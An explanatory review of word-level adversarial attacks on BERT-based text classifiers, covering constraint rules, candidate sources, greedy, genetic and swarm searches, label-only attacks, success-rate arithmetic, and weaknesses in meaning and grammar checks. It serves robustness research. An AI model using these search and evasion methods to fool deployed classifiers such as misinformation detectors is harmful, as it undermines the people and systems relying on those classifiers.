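# Natural-sounding word substitutions that fool fine-tuned transformer classifiers, and what they show about robustness claims

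## What is a word-level adversarial example, and what rules must it obey?

A word-level adversarial example is a text that differs from an ordinary one only in a few replaced words, and that a classifier gets wrong although it got the original right. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes one that differs from the original by a single letter. A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT correctly labels the film-review sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." as negative, but labels it positive when "film" is changed to "films".

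Researchers call the classifier under attack the target model. They run attacks, which are programs that search for such replacements, mostly to measure robustness, or how well a model's answers hold up under changes that should not matter. An attack may produce texts whose meaning has changed, so that the model's new answer is defensible and the model looks more fragile than it is. An attack may also be too weak to find the bad inputs that exist, which makes a defended model (one trained or wrapped to resist attacks) look more robust than it is. In both cases, the robustness figure depends on which changes the researchers accepted as fair.

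Attacks can also edit single characters or rewrite whole sentences. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, note that a spell-checker easily catches character edits. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting altered texts, adds that sentence rewrites succeed less often and change the meaning more, and treats word-level attacks as the main practical threat. Most of the influential experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used BERT or closely related models. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, and Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, still attacked BERT on several of the same datasets.

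### Target models and tasks

BERT is a transformer, a neural network that computes a vector for each word of a text from the words around it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context. A network trained this way is called a masked language model, and some attacks use one to propose replacement words.

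Fine-tuning turns the pre-trained network into a classifier. The developer adds one new layer, which takes the vector of a special marker at the start of the text and computes a score for each class. The scores become probabilities, and the probability of a class serves as the model's confidence in it. For a two-class task, the new layer adds only 2 × 768 weights to the smaller version of BERT, which has 110 million parameters. Training on labelled examples then adjusts all the parameters. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour per task on one of Google's cloud processors, which helps explain why so many researchers had a model to attack. RoBERTa, the other common target, is BERT with a revised pre-training procedure.

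The usual tasks are judging the sentiment of a review, sorting news by topic, and textual entailment. In entailment the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must say whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give these sizes for the datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Training examples | Average length (words) |
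|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Single sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 9,000 | 20 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews | Positive, negative | 25,000 | 215 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | Positive, negative | 560,000 | 152 |
| AG News | News titles with descriptions | World, sports, business, science/technology | 120,000 | 43 |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs based on image captions | Entailment, contradiction, neutral | 570,000 | 8 |
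| MultiNLI | Sentence pairs from speech, fiction, reports | Entailment, contradiction, neutral | 433,000 | 11 |

The last column matters because an attack can choose from a couple of hundred words in an IMDB review but only about eight in an SNLI sentence, where a single swap is already a large change.

### Why text needs stated rules

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. In the standard illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier call it a gibbon. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained why such a faint pattern works in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, changing every input by a tiny amount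 ε in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by εmn. With enough pixels, this increase is large even when ε is no bigger than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

This doesn't work for words, because there are no intermediate steps between "film" and "films", and a reader can see any swap. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which proposed one of the first synonym-swapping attacks, makes this point and adds that replacing one word can drastically alter a document's meaning.

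*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* points out that an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake, so the alteration doesn't strictly have to be invisible. But invisibility is useful because two pictures that look identical have the same right answer, and any change in the classifier's output must be a mistake. Pictures also have a natural measure of change, the distance ‖x − x̃‖ between the two arrays of pixel values, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses to state the phenomenon. For text, somebody has to specify which alterations are allowed.

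Morris and colleagues put this into a general form. Let F be the target model and x a text that F classifies correctly. The altered text x_adv is a successful adversarial example if

- G(F, x_adv) is true, where G is the goal of the attack, and
- C_i(x, x_adv) is true for every constraint C_1, …, C_n.

For a classifier, G usually means "any wrong label" (an untargeted attack) or "this particular wrong label" (a targeted attack). The constraints compare the altered text with the original and do not involve F, so human readers can be asked to judge whether an alteration is fair without knowing anything about the model.

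Other formulations fit the scheme or come close. Jin and colleagues required a changed prediction and a similarity score of at least ε between the two texts, which amounts to one goal and one constraint. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) requires the wrong label and then maximizes similarity, without setting a minimum score. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that many later studies use, builds each attack from a goal, constraints, a transformation that proposes replacements and a search method that chooses among them. The transformation and search method affect how an attack finds its examples, but not whether those examples count as adversarial.

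### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four kinds and show a violation of each by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

The semantics constraint, which requires the meaning to be preserved, rules out changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day". The grammar constraint rules out "Shall I compares thee", although readers would still understand it. Overlap constraints limit how many characters or short word sequences may differ, which excludes a version full of misspellings such as "5umm3r's". The last constraint, non-suspicion, requires the text to look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but "gonna" has no recorded use before 1806, so a reader who knows the sonnets would suspect tampering.

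Which of these rules apply depends on who is attacking and why. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs correct grammar. People who share pirated documents know the file has been altered and don't mind, as long as the content survives. A sentence that would go unnoticed in a small child's homework would stand out in an academic paper. Under Morris and colleagues' classification, synonym-swapping attacks are supposed to satisfy all four kinds of rule.

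In an actual attack, each C_i is an automatic test, such as a grammar checker or a similarity score with a threshold, that stands in for a judgement only a reader can make. A text can pass every test and still seem ungrammatical to readers or differ in meaning from the original.

What people are judging also needs splitting up, because an alteration can pass on one count and fail on another. Take an invented restaurant review, "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude", which any reader would call negative:

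| Altered text | Label-preserving | Meaning-preserving | Grammatical | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold and the waiter was *late*. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The soup was *gelid* and the waiter was rude. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The soup was cold and the waiter *were* rude. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The soup was *superb* and the waiter was *charming*. | No | No | Yes | Yes |

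An alteration is label-preserving if readers still give the text its original class, and meaning-preserving if they agree that it still says the same thing. Grammaticality means following the rules of grammar, and naturalness is how much the text reads as if a person had written it unaltered. The sentence about the late waiter is troublesome because it preserves the label but not the meaning. The review is still a complaint, so the sentence is a fair test of a sentiment classifier, but it is not an accurate paraphrase.

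Real attacks often produce this case. Singh and colleagues show an existing attack, A2T, changing "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in an AG News story about a space-tourism bill, which keeps the topic but makes the fact wrong. In entailment tasks, this kind of change can change the correct label. Jin and colleagues give the premise "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis "a kid is running", which follows from it. If an attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis, the hypothesis no longer follows, and a model that switches its answer to neutral is correct.

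Preserving the meaning is usually the stricter requirement, and a substitution that meets it usually keeps the correct label the same. Morris and colleagues note an exception. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Replacing "film" with "films" leaves the sentence grammatical and the review negative, though a strict reader could object that it now refers to several films instead of one.

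### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in their access to the target model, and Maheshwary and colleagues distinguish several cases. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error responds to small changes in the word vectors. A score-based attacker can only submit texts and see the confidence scores. TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, and the attack of Alzantot and colleagues are both score-based. A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. Liang and colleagues call the last two settings soft-label and hard-label.

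Attacks are harder without confidence scores. If a swap lowers the model's confidence in "negative" from 98% to 71%, the attacker knows to keep it and try another. With labels alone, both versions come back as "negative", so the attacker learns almost nothing. Maheshwary and colleagues therefore swap synonyms at random until the label changes, then restore as much of the original text as they can without changing the label back. They consider label-only access the realistic case because deployed services seldom reveal their scores. Each request for a prediction is called a query. Queries take time and may attract notice, so studies often limit their number.

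### Counting successes

The literature mostly reports two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds an accepted alteration that the model misclassifies. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test texts correctly, a clean accuracy of 90%. The attack leaves the other 100 alone, since the model already gets them wrong. It tries the 900 and succeeds on 720. The success rate is 720/900, or 80%, and the after-attack accuracy is 180/1,000, or 18%. In general,

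after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Conversely, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 36% means a success rate of 1 − 36/90, or 60%. Published figures agree with this calculation. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%, which gives a success rate of 86.6%. Morris and colleagues list the same rate for that attack and dataset. The rates for IMDB and Yelp also match, at 85.0% and 93.2%.

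The conversion holds only if the success rate excludes texts the model misclassified before the attack. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only correctly classified texts, so that a poor model would not make the attack look good, and *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) uses the same denominator. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), a paper on defences, instead defines accuracy under attack as 100 minus the success rate. If that rate covers only texts the model originally classified correctly, the example above gives 20% instead of 18%. The gap widens as the success rate falls. At a 10% success rate, the figures are 90% and 81%, and a reader could mistake this difference for the effect of a defence.

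Success rates are hard to compare across attacks that follow different rules. Singh and colleagues ran three attacks against one BERT model on MR, where its clean accuracy was 84.2%. Accuracy fell to 59.8% under A2T, 36.5% under BAE and 19.5% under their own attack, giving success rates of roughly 29%, 57% and 77%. But their attack enforces no limit on part of speech or similarity, and it changed 21% of the words, while the others changed 12% and 14%. In one review, it replaced "dramatic" with "whopping" to produce "naturally whopping piece of low-budget filmmaking". It is therefore unclear from the success rates how much of the extra success came from a better search and how much from looser rules.

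The attacker's access to the model and the query limit affect success rates just as much. Liang and colleagues let attackers see only the predicted label and allowed 100 queries per text, too few to try each word of an average Yelp review even once. The best success rate against BERT was 47.5% on MR and 9.7% on Yelp. TextFooler reached 93.2% on Yelp using confidence scores and an average of 827 queries per review.

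An attack's success rate depends on which substitutions its rules allow. An attacker who may replace "dull" with "superb" can change almost any sentiment classifier's prediction on almost any review, but the new prediction will be correct because the review's meaning has changed. The success rate is zero if no changes are allowed, and the designer of an attack can get nearly any rate in between by moving a threshold. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's rules to make TFAdjusted, the success rate fell from more than 80% to below 20%.

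## How does an attack find the words to change and their replacements?

An attack combines a candidate set, which lists the possible replacements for each word, with a search method, which decides which words to replace, in what order and with which candidates. If ten words in a film-review sentence can each stay as they are or be replaced by one of 50 candidates, the sentence has 51¹⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹⁷, so the search has to be selective. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi et al., 2019) treats the two parts as separate problems. This helps because the candidate set determines which adversarial examples exist to be found, while the search method affects how many of them the attack finds, how many words it changes and how many queries it needs.

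### Where the candidates come from

The most obvious source of replacements is a thesaurus. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) took synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, for their attack PWWS, described in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but PWWS pools the groups. The word "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" therefore gets "urge" as a candidate along with "commend", as Chiang and Lee (2022) point out in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*. For names of people, places and organisations, PWWS uses the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts of the correct class, a swap that changes the facts of a story by design.

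TextFooler and the attack of Alzantot and colleagues, which later papers call Genetic, use word vectors to find candidate replacements. Ordinary word vectors are a poor guide to synonyms because they place words that occur in similar sentences close together, including opposites such as "good" and "bad". Both attacks therefore use vectors adjusted by counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. TextFooler takes up to 50 of a word's nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and keeps those with the same part of speech. Genetic takes the eight nearest within a fixed distance, then uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words.

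The vectors are the same in every sentence, so when a word has several meanings, the attack may choose a synonym for the wrong one. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym-based attack may replace "poor" with "broke". The BAE attack instead hides the word and has BERT predict what belongs in the gap, taking the 50 most likely predictions as candidates. These fit the sentence but can change its meaning. For "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good". BAE therefore discards candidates that have a different part of speech from the original word or that lower the sentence-encoder similarity (the cosine between a sentence encoder's vectors for the two texts) too far.

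*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents CLARE, an attack that also hides words and uses a small version of RoBERTa to fill the gaps. CLARE can insert a word, turning "I recommend" into "I highly recommend", or merge two words into one, turning "New York" into "York". Some versions of BAE insert words too. Texts edited in these ways aren't strictly word-level adversarial examples.

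*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives BERT the whole sentence with no words hidden. BERT still ranks the likely words for every position, and because the input includes the original word, the ranking tends to favour similar words. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", nothing in the sentence would indicate whether the missing word was "cat" or "dog". Leaving the sentence whole also means that BERT has to run only once per text to propose candidates. The candidates can still include antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack uses a dictionary to remove them.

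Chiang and Lee call these two methods mask-infilling and reconstruction, but they list BERT-Attack under mask-infilling and BAE under reconstruction, which is the reverse of what the original papers show. BAE's pseudocode replaces the word with a mask, while Li, Ma and colleagues write of BERT-Attack that "we do not mask the chosen word". CLARE does use masking, as Chiang and Lee say. The mix-up doesn't undermine their measurements of candidate quality, since they ran both methods themselves. But anyone applying those measurements to the original attacks needs to use the mask-infilling results for BAE and the reconstruction results for BERT-Attack.

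Zang and colleagues built their attack, SememePSO, on HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 units of meaning called sememes. One word can replace another if a sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, this gives an average of 11.0 candidates per word, compared with 3.1 from WordNet and 3.3 from Genetic's method. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet gives no synonyms, Genetic's method gives six words, including "tart" and "shoemaker", and HowNet gives 63, including "cake", "cheese" and "popcorn". Replacing "pie" with "popcorn" would keep the sentiment of the review but change the event it describes.

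### A TextFooler run, step by step

Most attacks search greedily, which means that they make the best available change at each step and never go back. TextFooler is the standard example. Take an invented review, "The plot is dull and the acting feels wooden", which a classifier calls negative with 96% confidence. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

TextFooler first measures how much each word matters. It deletes one word at a time, submits the rest of the text and records the fall in confidence:

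importance of w = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w),

where F_Y is the model's confidence in the correct label Y. If a deletion changes the model's answer by itself, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label, which moves the word further up the ranking.

| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 61% | 0.35 |
| wooden | 74% | 0.22 |
| feels | 93% | 0.03 |
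| plot | 94% | 0.02 |
| acting | 95% | 0.01 |
| the, is, and, the | 95–96% | 0.00–0.01 |

"The plot is and the acting feels wooden" isn't a proper sentence, but this doesn't matter because it is only a probe. TextFooler then removes stop words such as "the" and "is" from the ranking, to avoid wrecking the grammar. It goes through the remaining words in order, testing the candidates for each:

| Word | Candidate | Outcome | Confidence in "negative" |
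|---|---|---|---|
| dull | bore | Rejected: wrong part of speech | – |
| dull | blunt | Rejected: sentence too dissimilar | – |
| dull | boring | Tried | 97% |
| dull | bland | Tried | 88% |
| dull | drab | Tried and kept | 71% |
| wooden | timber | Rejected: wrong part of speech | – |
| wooden | stiff | Tried | 58% |
| wooden | oaken | Tried | 44% |
| wooden | rigid | Tried and kept | 47% |

No candidate for "dull" changes the model's answer, so TextFooler keeps "drab", which lowers the confidence most, and moves on to "wooden". Now either "oaken" or "rigid" lowers the confidence below 50% and switches the answer to "positive". When several candidates succeed, TextFooler picks the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, even if another fools the model more. Here it picks "rigid" if the sentence encoder gives that version the higher similarity score.

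The result is "The plot is drab and the acting feels rigid", which readers would still call negative. TextFooler changed two of the nine words and used 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and six for the candidates it tried. Candidates rejected for their part of speech or low similarity required no queries, because TextFooler can check both without the target model. The attack would have failed if TextFooler had reached the end of the ranking without changing the model's answer.

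### TextFooler's results against BERT

Jin and colleagues first posted their paper in July 2019, and a conference published it in 2020. They drew 1,000 test texts from each dataset and got these results against BERT:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
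| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news articles | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

These figures started the debate about how fragile BERT is. A leading model got nearly everything wrong after an attack changed at most 22% of the words on average, and Jin and colleagues maintained that the altered texts kept their meaning and were grammatically acceptable. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a child with wet hair holding a beach ball. BERT correctly answered "neutral" to the hypothesis "The child is at the beach", since people can hold beach balls elsewhere, but switched to "entailment" when the hypothesis became "The youngster is at the shore."

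TextFooler tried many versions of each review and counted a success as soon as one fooled BERT, so the after-attack accuracy of 11.5% on MR describes the worst case the search could find, not BERT's accuracy on reworded reviews in general. Many of the texts that fooled BERT did not fool other models. On IMDB, an older convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of them. On SNLI, two older entailment models got only 58.2% and 54.6% right, possibly because swaps in such short sentences more often change the correct answer.

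The importance ranking was essential to the attack. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on MR, 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI.

PWWS uses a more elaborate ranking. A word can matter a great deal to the model and still have no synonym that does any damage, and TextFooler discovers this only when it reaches the word. PWWS first finds the best candidate for every word. It then ranks the words by

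H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i,

where ΔP_i is the fall in confidence that the best candidate for word i causes, and S_i is the fall when an "unknown" marker takes the word's place. The softmax function turns the S values into positive weights that add up to 1. If the S values lie between 0 and 1, the largest weight is at most e, or about 2.7, times the smallest, so ΔP usually does most of the ordering.

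Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on older networks, not on transformers. With a convolutional network on IMDB, PWWS cut accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5%. Replacing words in the order they appear cut it nearly as far, to 10.0%, but changed 15.1% of the words, compared with 3.8% for PWWS. This fits with Jin and colleagues' result. An attack that can keep replacing words until the classifier's answer changes will often succeed in any order. The order matters much more when the number of changes is limited, and limits are common because a text with more replaced words is more likely to seem odd to a reader.

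### The language-model attacks of 2020

BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE all kept the greedy search and mainly changed the candidate replacements. BERT-Attack ranks words by masking each one instead of deleting it. On IMDB, it lowered BERT's accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries per review and changed 4.4% of the words. TextFooler lowered it to 13.6% with 1,134 queries and changed 6.1%. On AG News, BERT-Attack lowered accuracy to 10.6% with 213 queries per article, again changing fewer words than TextFooler.

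When BAE could only replace words, it was weaker than TextFooler: in Garg and Ramakrishnan's experiments, BERT's accuracy on MR was 44.1% under BAE and 30.7% under TextFooler. BAE did better only when it also inserted new words next to the ones it replaced, which lowered accuracy to 19.2%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT's predictions can't disturb a classifier that started from the same parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT-Attack also takes its candidates from BERT and it beat TextFooler. Unlike BAE, though, BERT-Attack doesn't require replacements to have the same part of speech, and it leaves the original word visible to BERT. TextFooler's result on MR also differs between papers, from 11.5% in the original to 30.7% here, so a figure from one paper is a poor basis for judging an attack in another.

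CLARE chooses an edit for each position before it chooses which positions to change. It compares the best replacement, insertion and merger at each position and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. It then applies these edits one at a time, starting with the most damaging, until the model's prediction changes or CLARE reaches a limit. On AG News, Li, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 79.1% against BERT with 6.1% of the words changed. In the same tests, BERT-Attack succeeded 63.4% of the time with 7.9% changed, and TextFooler 56.1% with 23.3%. Some of CLARE's advantage comes from having three kinds of edit to choose from, not just from better replacement words.

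### Searches that keep several versions

A greedy search can miss a better combination of substitutions because it doesn't revise its earlier choices. In the invented review, TextFooler chose "drab" before it reached "wooden", and would have kept "drab" even if "bland" had worked better with a later swap. Other search methods avoid this by working on several versions of the text at once.

Genetic keeps a population of 60 altered texts. It makes each one by picking a word at random, with a preference for words that have many neighbours, and replacing it with the candidate that most raises the model's confidence in the wrong label. If no text fools the model, Genetic copies the best one into the next generation and fills the remaining places with children. To make a child, it draws two parents, favouring texts that come closest to fooling the model, and takes each word at random from one parent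 or the other. A child of "The plot is drab and the acting feels wooden" and "The plot is dull and the acting feels rigid" could inherit both "drab" and "rigid". Genetic then makes one more random change to each child and repeats the process for up to 20 generations.

On IMDB reviews, Genetic, which searches using a population of altered texts, fooled an LSTM, an older type of network, in 97% of cases. Making the same kind of change greedily, without a population, succeeded in only 52%. But searching with a population takes many queries. When Li, Ma and colleagues compared attacks on BERT using AG News, Genetic needed 3,495 queries per text, nearly ten times as many as TextFooler, and left BERT's accuracy at 51%. The comparison puts Genetic's search method at a disadvantage, because Genetic chooses among at most four candidates for each word and TextFooler among up to 50.

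SememePSO uses particle swarm optimization, a technique inspired by flocks of birds. Each "particle" is an altered text, which starts out with one word changed. The attack remembers the best version that each particle has reached and the best that the whole swarm has reached, where "best" means the highest confidence in the wrong label. In every round, a particle may copy words from its own best version and then from the swarm's. Early on, the probability of moving towards its own best is 0.8 and towards the swarm's best 0.2. By the last round these values have swapped, so the particles explore first and converge later. A particle may also receive a random new swap, with probability

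max(0, 1 − 2m),

where m is the share of words it has already changed. The probability is 80% when a tenth of the words are different and zero once half of them are.

Zang and colleagues combined different candidate sources and search methods to see how much each contributed. These are some of their success rates against BERT on SST-2:

| Candidates | PWWS's greedy search | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|
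| WordNet synonyms | 64.6% | 80.9% |
| HowNet sememes | 74.8% | 91.2% |

The better search added about 16 percentage points with either set of candidates, and the larger set added about 10 with either search. A longer list of candidates alone can therefore make a model look a good deal more fragile.

Beam search lies between greedy and population methods. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) extends an attack that follows several partly altered texts in parallel, making one more change to each at every step. Once the attack has found a set number of texts that fool the model, it stops and picks the one closest in meaning to the original, as measured by an automatic score. The 2025 version can also delete words.

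### Searching with labels alone

All the searches so far need the model's confidence scores, but the attack of Maheshwary and colleagues needs only its predicted label. It swaps in random synonyms from the counter-fitted embeddings until the label changes, replacing at most 30% of the words. It then restores original words, starting with those that most increase the text's similarity to the original. Finally, it improves the text with a genetic search like that of Alzantot and colleagues, except that this search favours texts similar to the original instead of texts that come close to fooling the model. It discards any version that no longer fools the model.

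On IMDB, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring original words reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic search reduced it to 3.1%. Sometimes replacing one word changed the prediction, as when BERT classified "Highly watchable stuff" as positive but "Exceedingly watchable stuff" as negative. BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 7.4%, lower than under TextFooler, even though TextFooler has access to confidence scores.

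Maheshwary and colleagues' attack does better than TextFooler with less information, partly because it keeps revising the text and has no minimum similarity to meet. TextFooler never takes back a swap and rejects candidates that lower the similarity too far. Maheshwary and colleagues also use a genetic search that handles 30 versions of the text at a time for up to 100 rounds, so it can examine thousands of versions. Liang and colleagues later set a hard limit of 100 queries for label-only attacks, which rules out a search this large.

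The attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Candidates | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic (2018) | Counter-fitted neighbours that a language model accepts | Genetic, for confidence in the wrong label |
| PWWS (2019) | WordNet synonyms and names | Greedy, by importance and best available swap |
| TextFooler (2019) | Counter-fitted neighbours | Greedy, by deletion |
| SememePSO (2019) | Words with the same sememes | Particle swarm |
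| BAE (2020) | BERT's predictions for a hidden word | Greedy, by deletion |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | BERT's predictions with nothing hidden | Greedy, by hiding words |
| CLARE (2020) | RoBERTa's predictions for a gap | Greedy, by most damaging edit |
| Maheshwary and colleagues (2020) | Counter-fitted neighbours | Random start, then genetic, for similarity |

### What recent attacks add

Ranking by deletion takes one query per word before the attack has changed anything. Recent work has tried to find the important words with fewer queries. One method, binary selection, cuts the text in half, removes each half in turn and continues with the half whose removal lowers the model's confidence more. It takes about 16 queries to find one word in a 200-word review, instead of 200. But it has to start again for the next word, and it can miss an important word that is surrounded by unimportant ones.

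Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, tested binary selection against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with WordNet synonyms as candidates. On IMDB, binary selection needed 484 queries per successful attack, compared with 425 for plain deletion. Their own method removes whole sentences to find the most influential one, splits that sentence further if it is long, and deletes single words once the remaining piece is short enough. It needed 362 queries and had a success rate of 98%, compared with 99% for plain deletion.

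Belde and colleagues report savings of up to 25.82%, and illustrate them with the drop from 484 to 362 queries. Compared with plain deletion, which most attacks use, the saving in this example is about 15%. Savings are smaller elsewhere. On Yelp, their best methods needed 319 queries against DistilBERT instead of 329. Against DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, the best result on IMDB was 295 instead of 303. These methods reduce the number of queries an attack needs, but success rates against both models hardly changed.

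GAversary, the 2026 attack by Singh and colleagues, is designed to succeed more often rather than to use fewer queries. It uses a genetic search, like the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, but finds candidate replacements differently. It hides a randomly chosen word, estimates from up to four words on either side which word vector would fit the gap, and considers the words closest to that vector. It then inserts the one that pushes the model furthest towards a wrong answer. In one AG News story that fooled BERT, it changed "Congress" to "Senate" and "final frontier" to "ultimate frontier".

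GAversary beat BAE and A2T by a wide margin on MR, but it followed looser rules and changed more words. The same is true on AG News, where it reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%, compared with 81.6% for BAE and 82.9% for A2T. GAversary changed 12.3% of the words, while BAE changed 7.3% and A2T changed 7.7%. It also used 218 queries per text, compared with 123 for BAE and 27 for A2T, which ranks words by gradients instead of by deleting them.

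Seven years earlier, TextFooler had reduced BERT's accuracy on the same dataset to 12.5%, compared with 73.2% under GAversary. BERT hadn't become more robust in the meantime. TextFooler changed 22.0% of the words and made 357 queries, and the two papers used different attack settings.

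## How do attacks check fluency and meaning, and what do the checks miss?

An attack tries too many versions of a text for anyone to read them while it runs, so it relies on automatic checks of meaning, grammar and fluency. Li and colleagues described the output of their attack, BERT-Attack, as fluent and faithful in meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan claimed that their attack, BAE, produced more grammatical and coherent text than earlier attacks. The accuracy of these claims depends partly on how well the checks work.

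### Checks on meaning

The simplest check compares a word with its replacement. If u and v are their vectors, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In counter-fitted embeddings, perfect synonyms should score 1 and perfect antonyms 0. The attack rejects any replacement that scores below a threshold.

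Papers sometimes state the same threshold in different ways. Morris and colleagues give the Genetic attack's threshold as a cosine of 0.75, while Chiang and Lee list a maximum squared-error distance of 0.5. The two are equivalent for vectors of length 1, because then ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), which is 0.5 when the cosine is 0.75.

The sentence-encoder check applies the same formula to the vectors of the original and altered texts. Most attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). Morris and colleagues report that USE's scores had a correlation of 0.782 with human similarity ratings on a standard benchmark of sentence pairs. That's a respectable result, but an attack needs an encoder that can tell apart two sentences that share nearly all their words, and most sentence encoders don't learn to do this.

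Length is also a problem because a single swap affects the similarity score less in a longer text, as Morris (2020) points out in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*. TextFooler and BAE therefore compare only a 15-word window, with the replaced word in the middle and seven words on each side. BERT-Attack compares the full texts.

Texts shorter than the window mostly escape the similarity check. TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the check for them. BAE kept most of TextFooler's settings but lowered the threshold to 0.1 for short inputs, which accepts almost anything, according to an email from its developers to TextAttack's. This probably explains why, when Jin and colleagues removed the check in the TextFooler paper, BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. SNLI hypotheses average eight words, so the check hardly applied to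 them in the first place. Jin and colleagues saw that similarity scores barely changed on the entailment datasets and suggested that USE is less sensitive to changes in short sentences, which may also be true.

Some attacks also limit the share of words they may change. BERT-Attack's limit is 40%, but its developers told the TextAttack developers that they set the limit to save queries on difficult texts, not to preserve meaning. Such a limit can't do much to preserve meaning, since a single swap, such as "good" to "bad", can reverse a review.

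### Checks on grammar and fluency

The part-of-speech check labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and rejects a replacement whose label differs from the original word's. TextAttack's version of TextFooler, however, lets nouns and verbs replace each other. Jin and colleagues list errors that got through in their own experiments. "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle", which they attribute to "biking" being both a noun and a verb. In a sentence about a man who shows the ransom money, "testify" replaced "shows". "Testify" is a verb, as the check requires, but it has the wrong ending and matches a different sense of "show".

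LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, looks for grammatical errors directly. It combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on rare word sequences and a language model that spots commonly confused words. An attack that uses it accepts a text if

errors(x_adv) − errors(x) ≤ k,

where k is the number of additional errors allowed, normally zero. Subtracting the original's errors matters because real reviews contain mistakes too. TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE all lack this check. When Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool on TextFooler's output, it found more errors in the altered text than in the original in 50% of cases.

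Language models offer a way to measure fluency. The model estimates the probability p of each word given the words before it, and the perplexity of a text with n words is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

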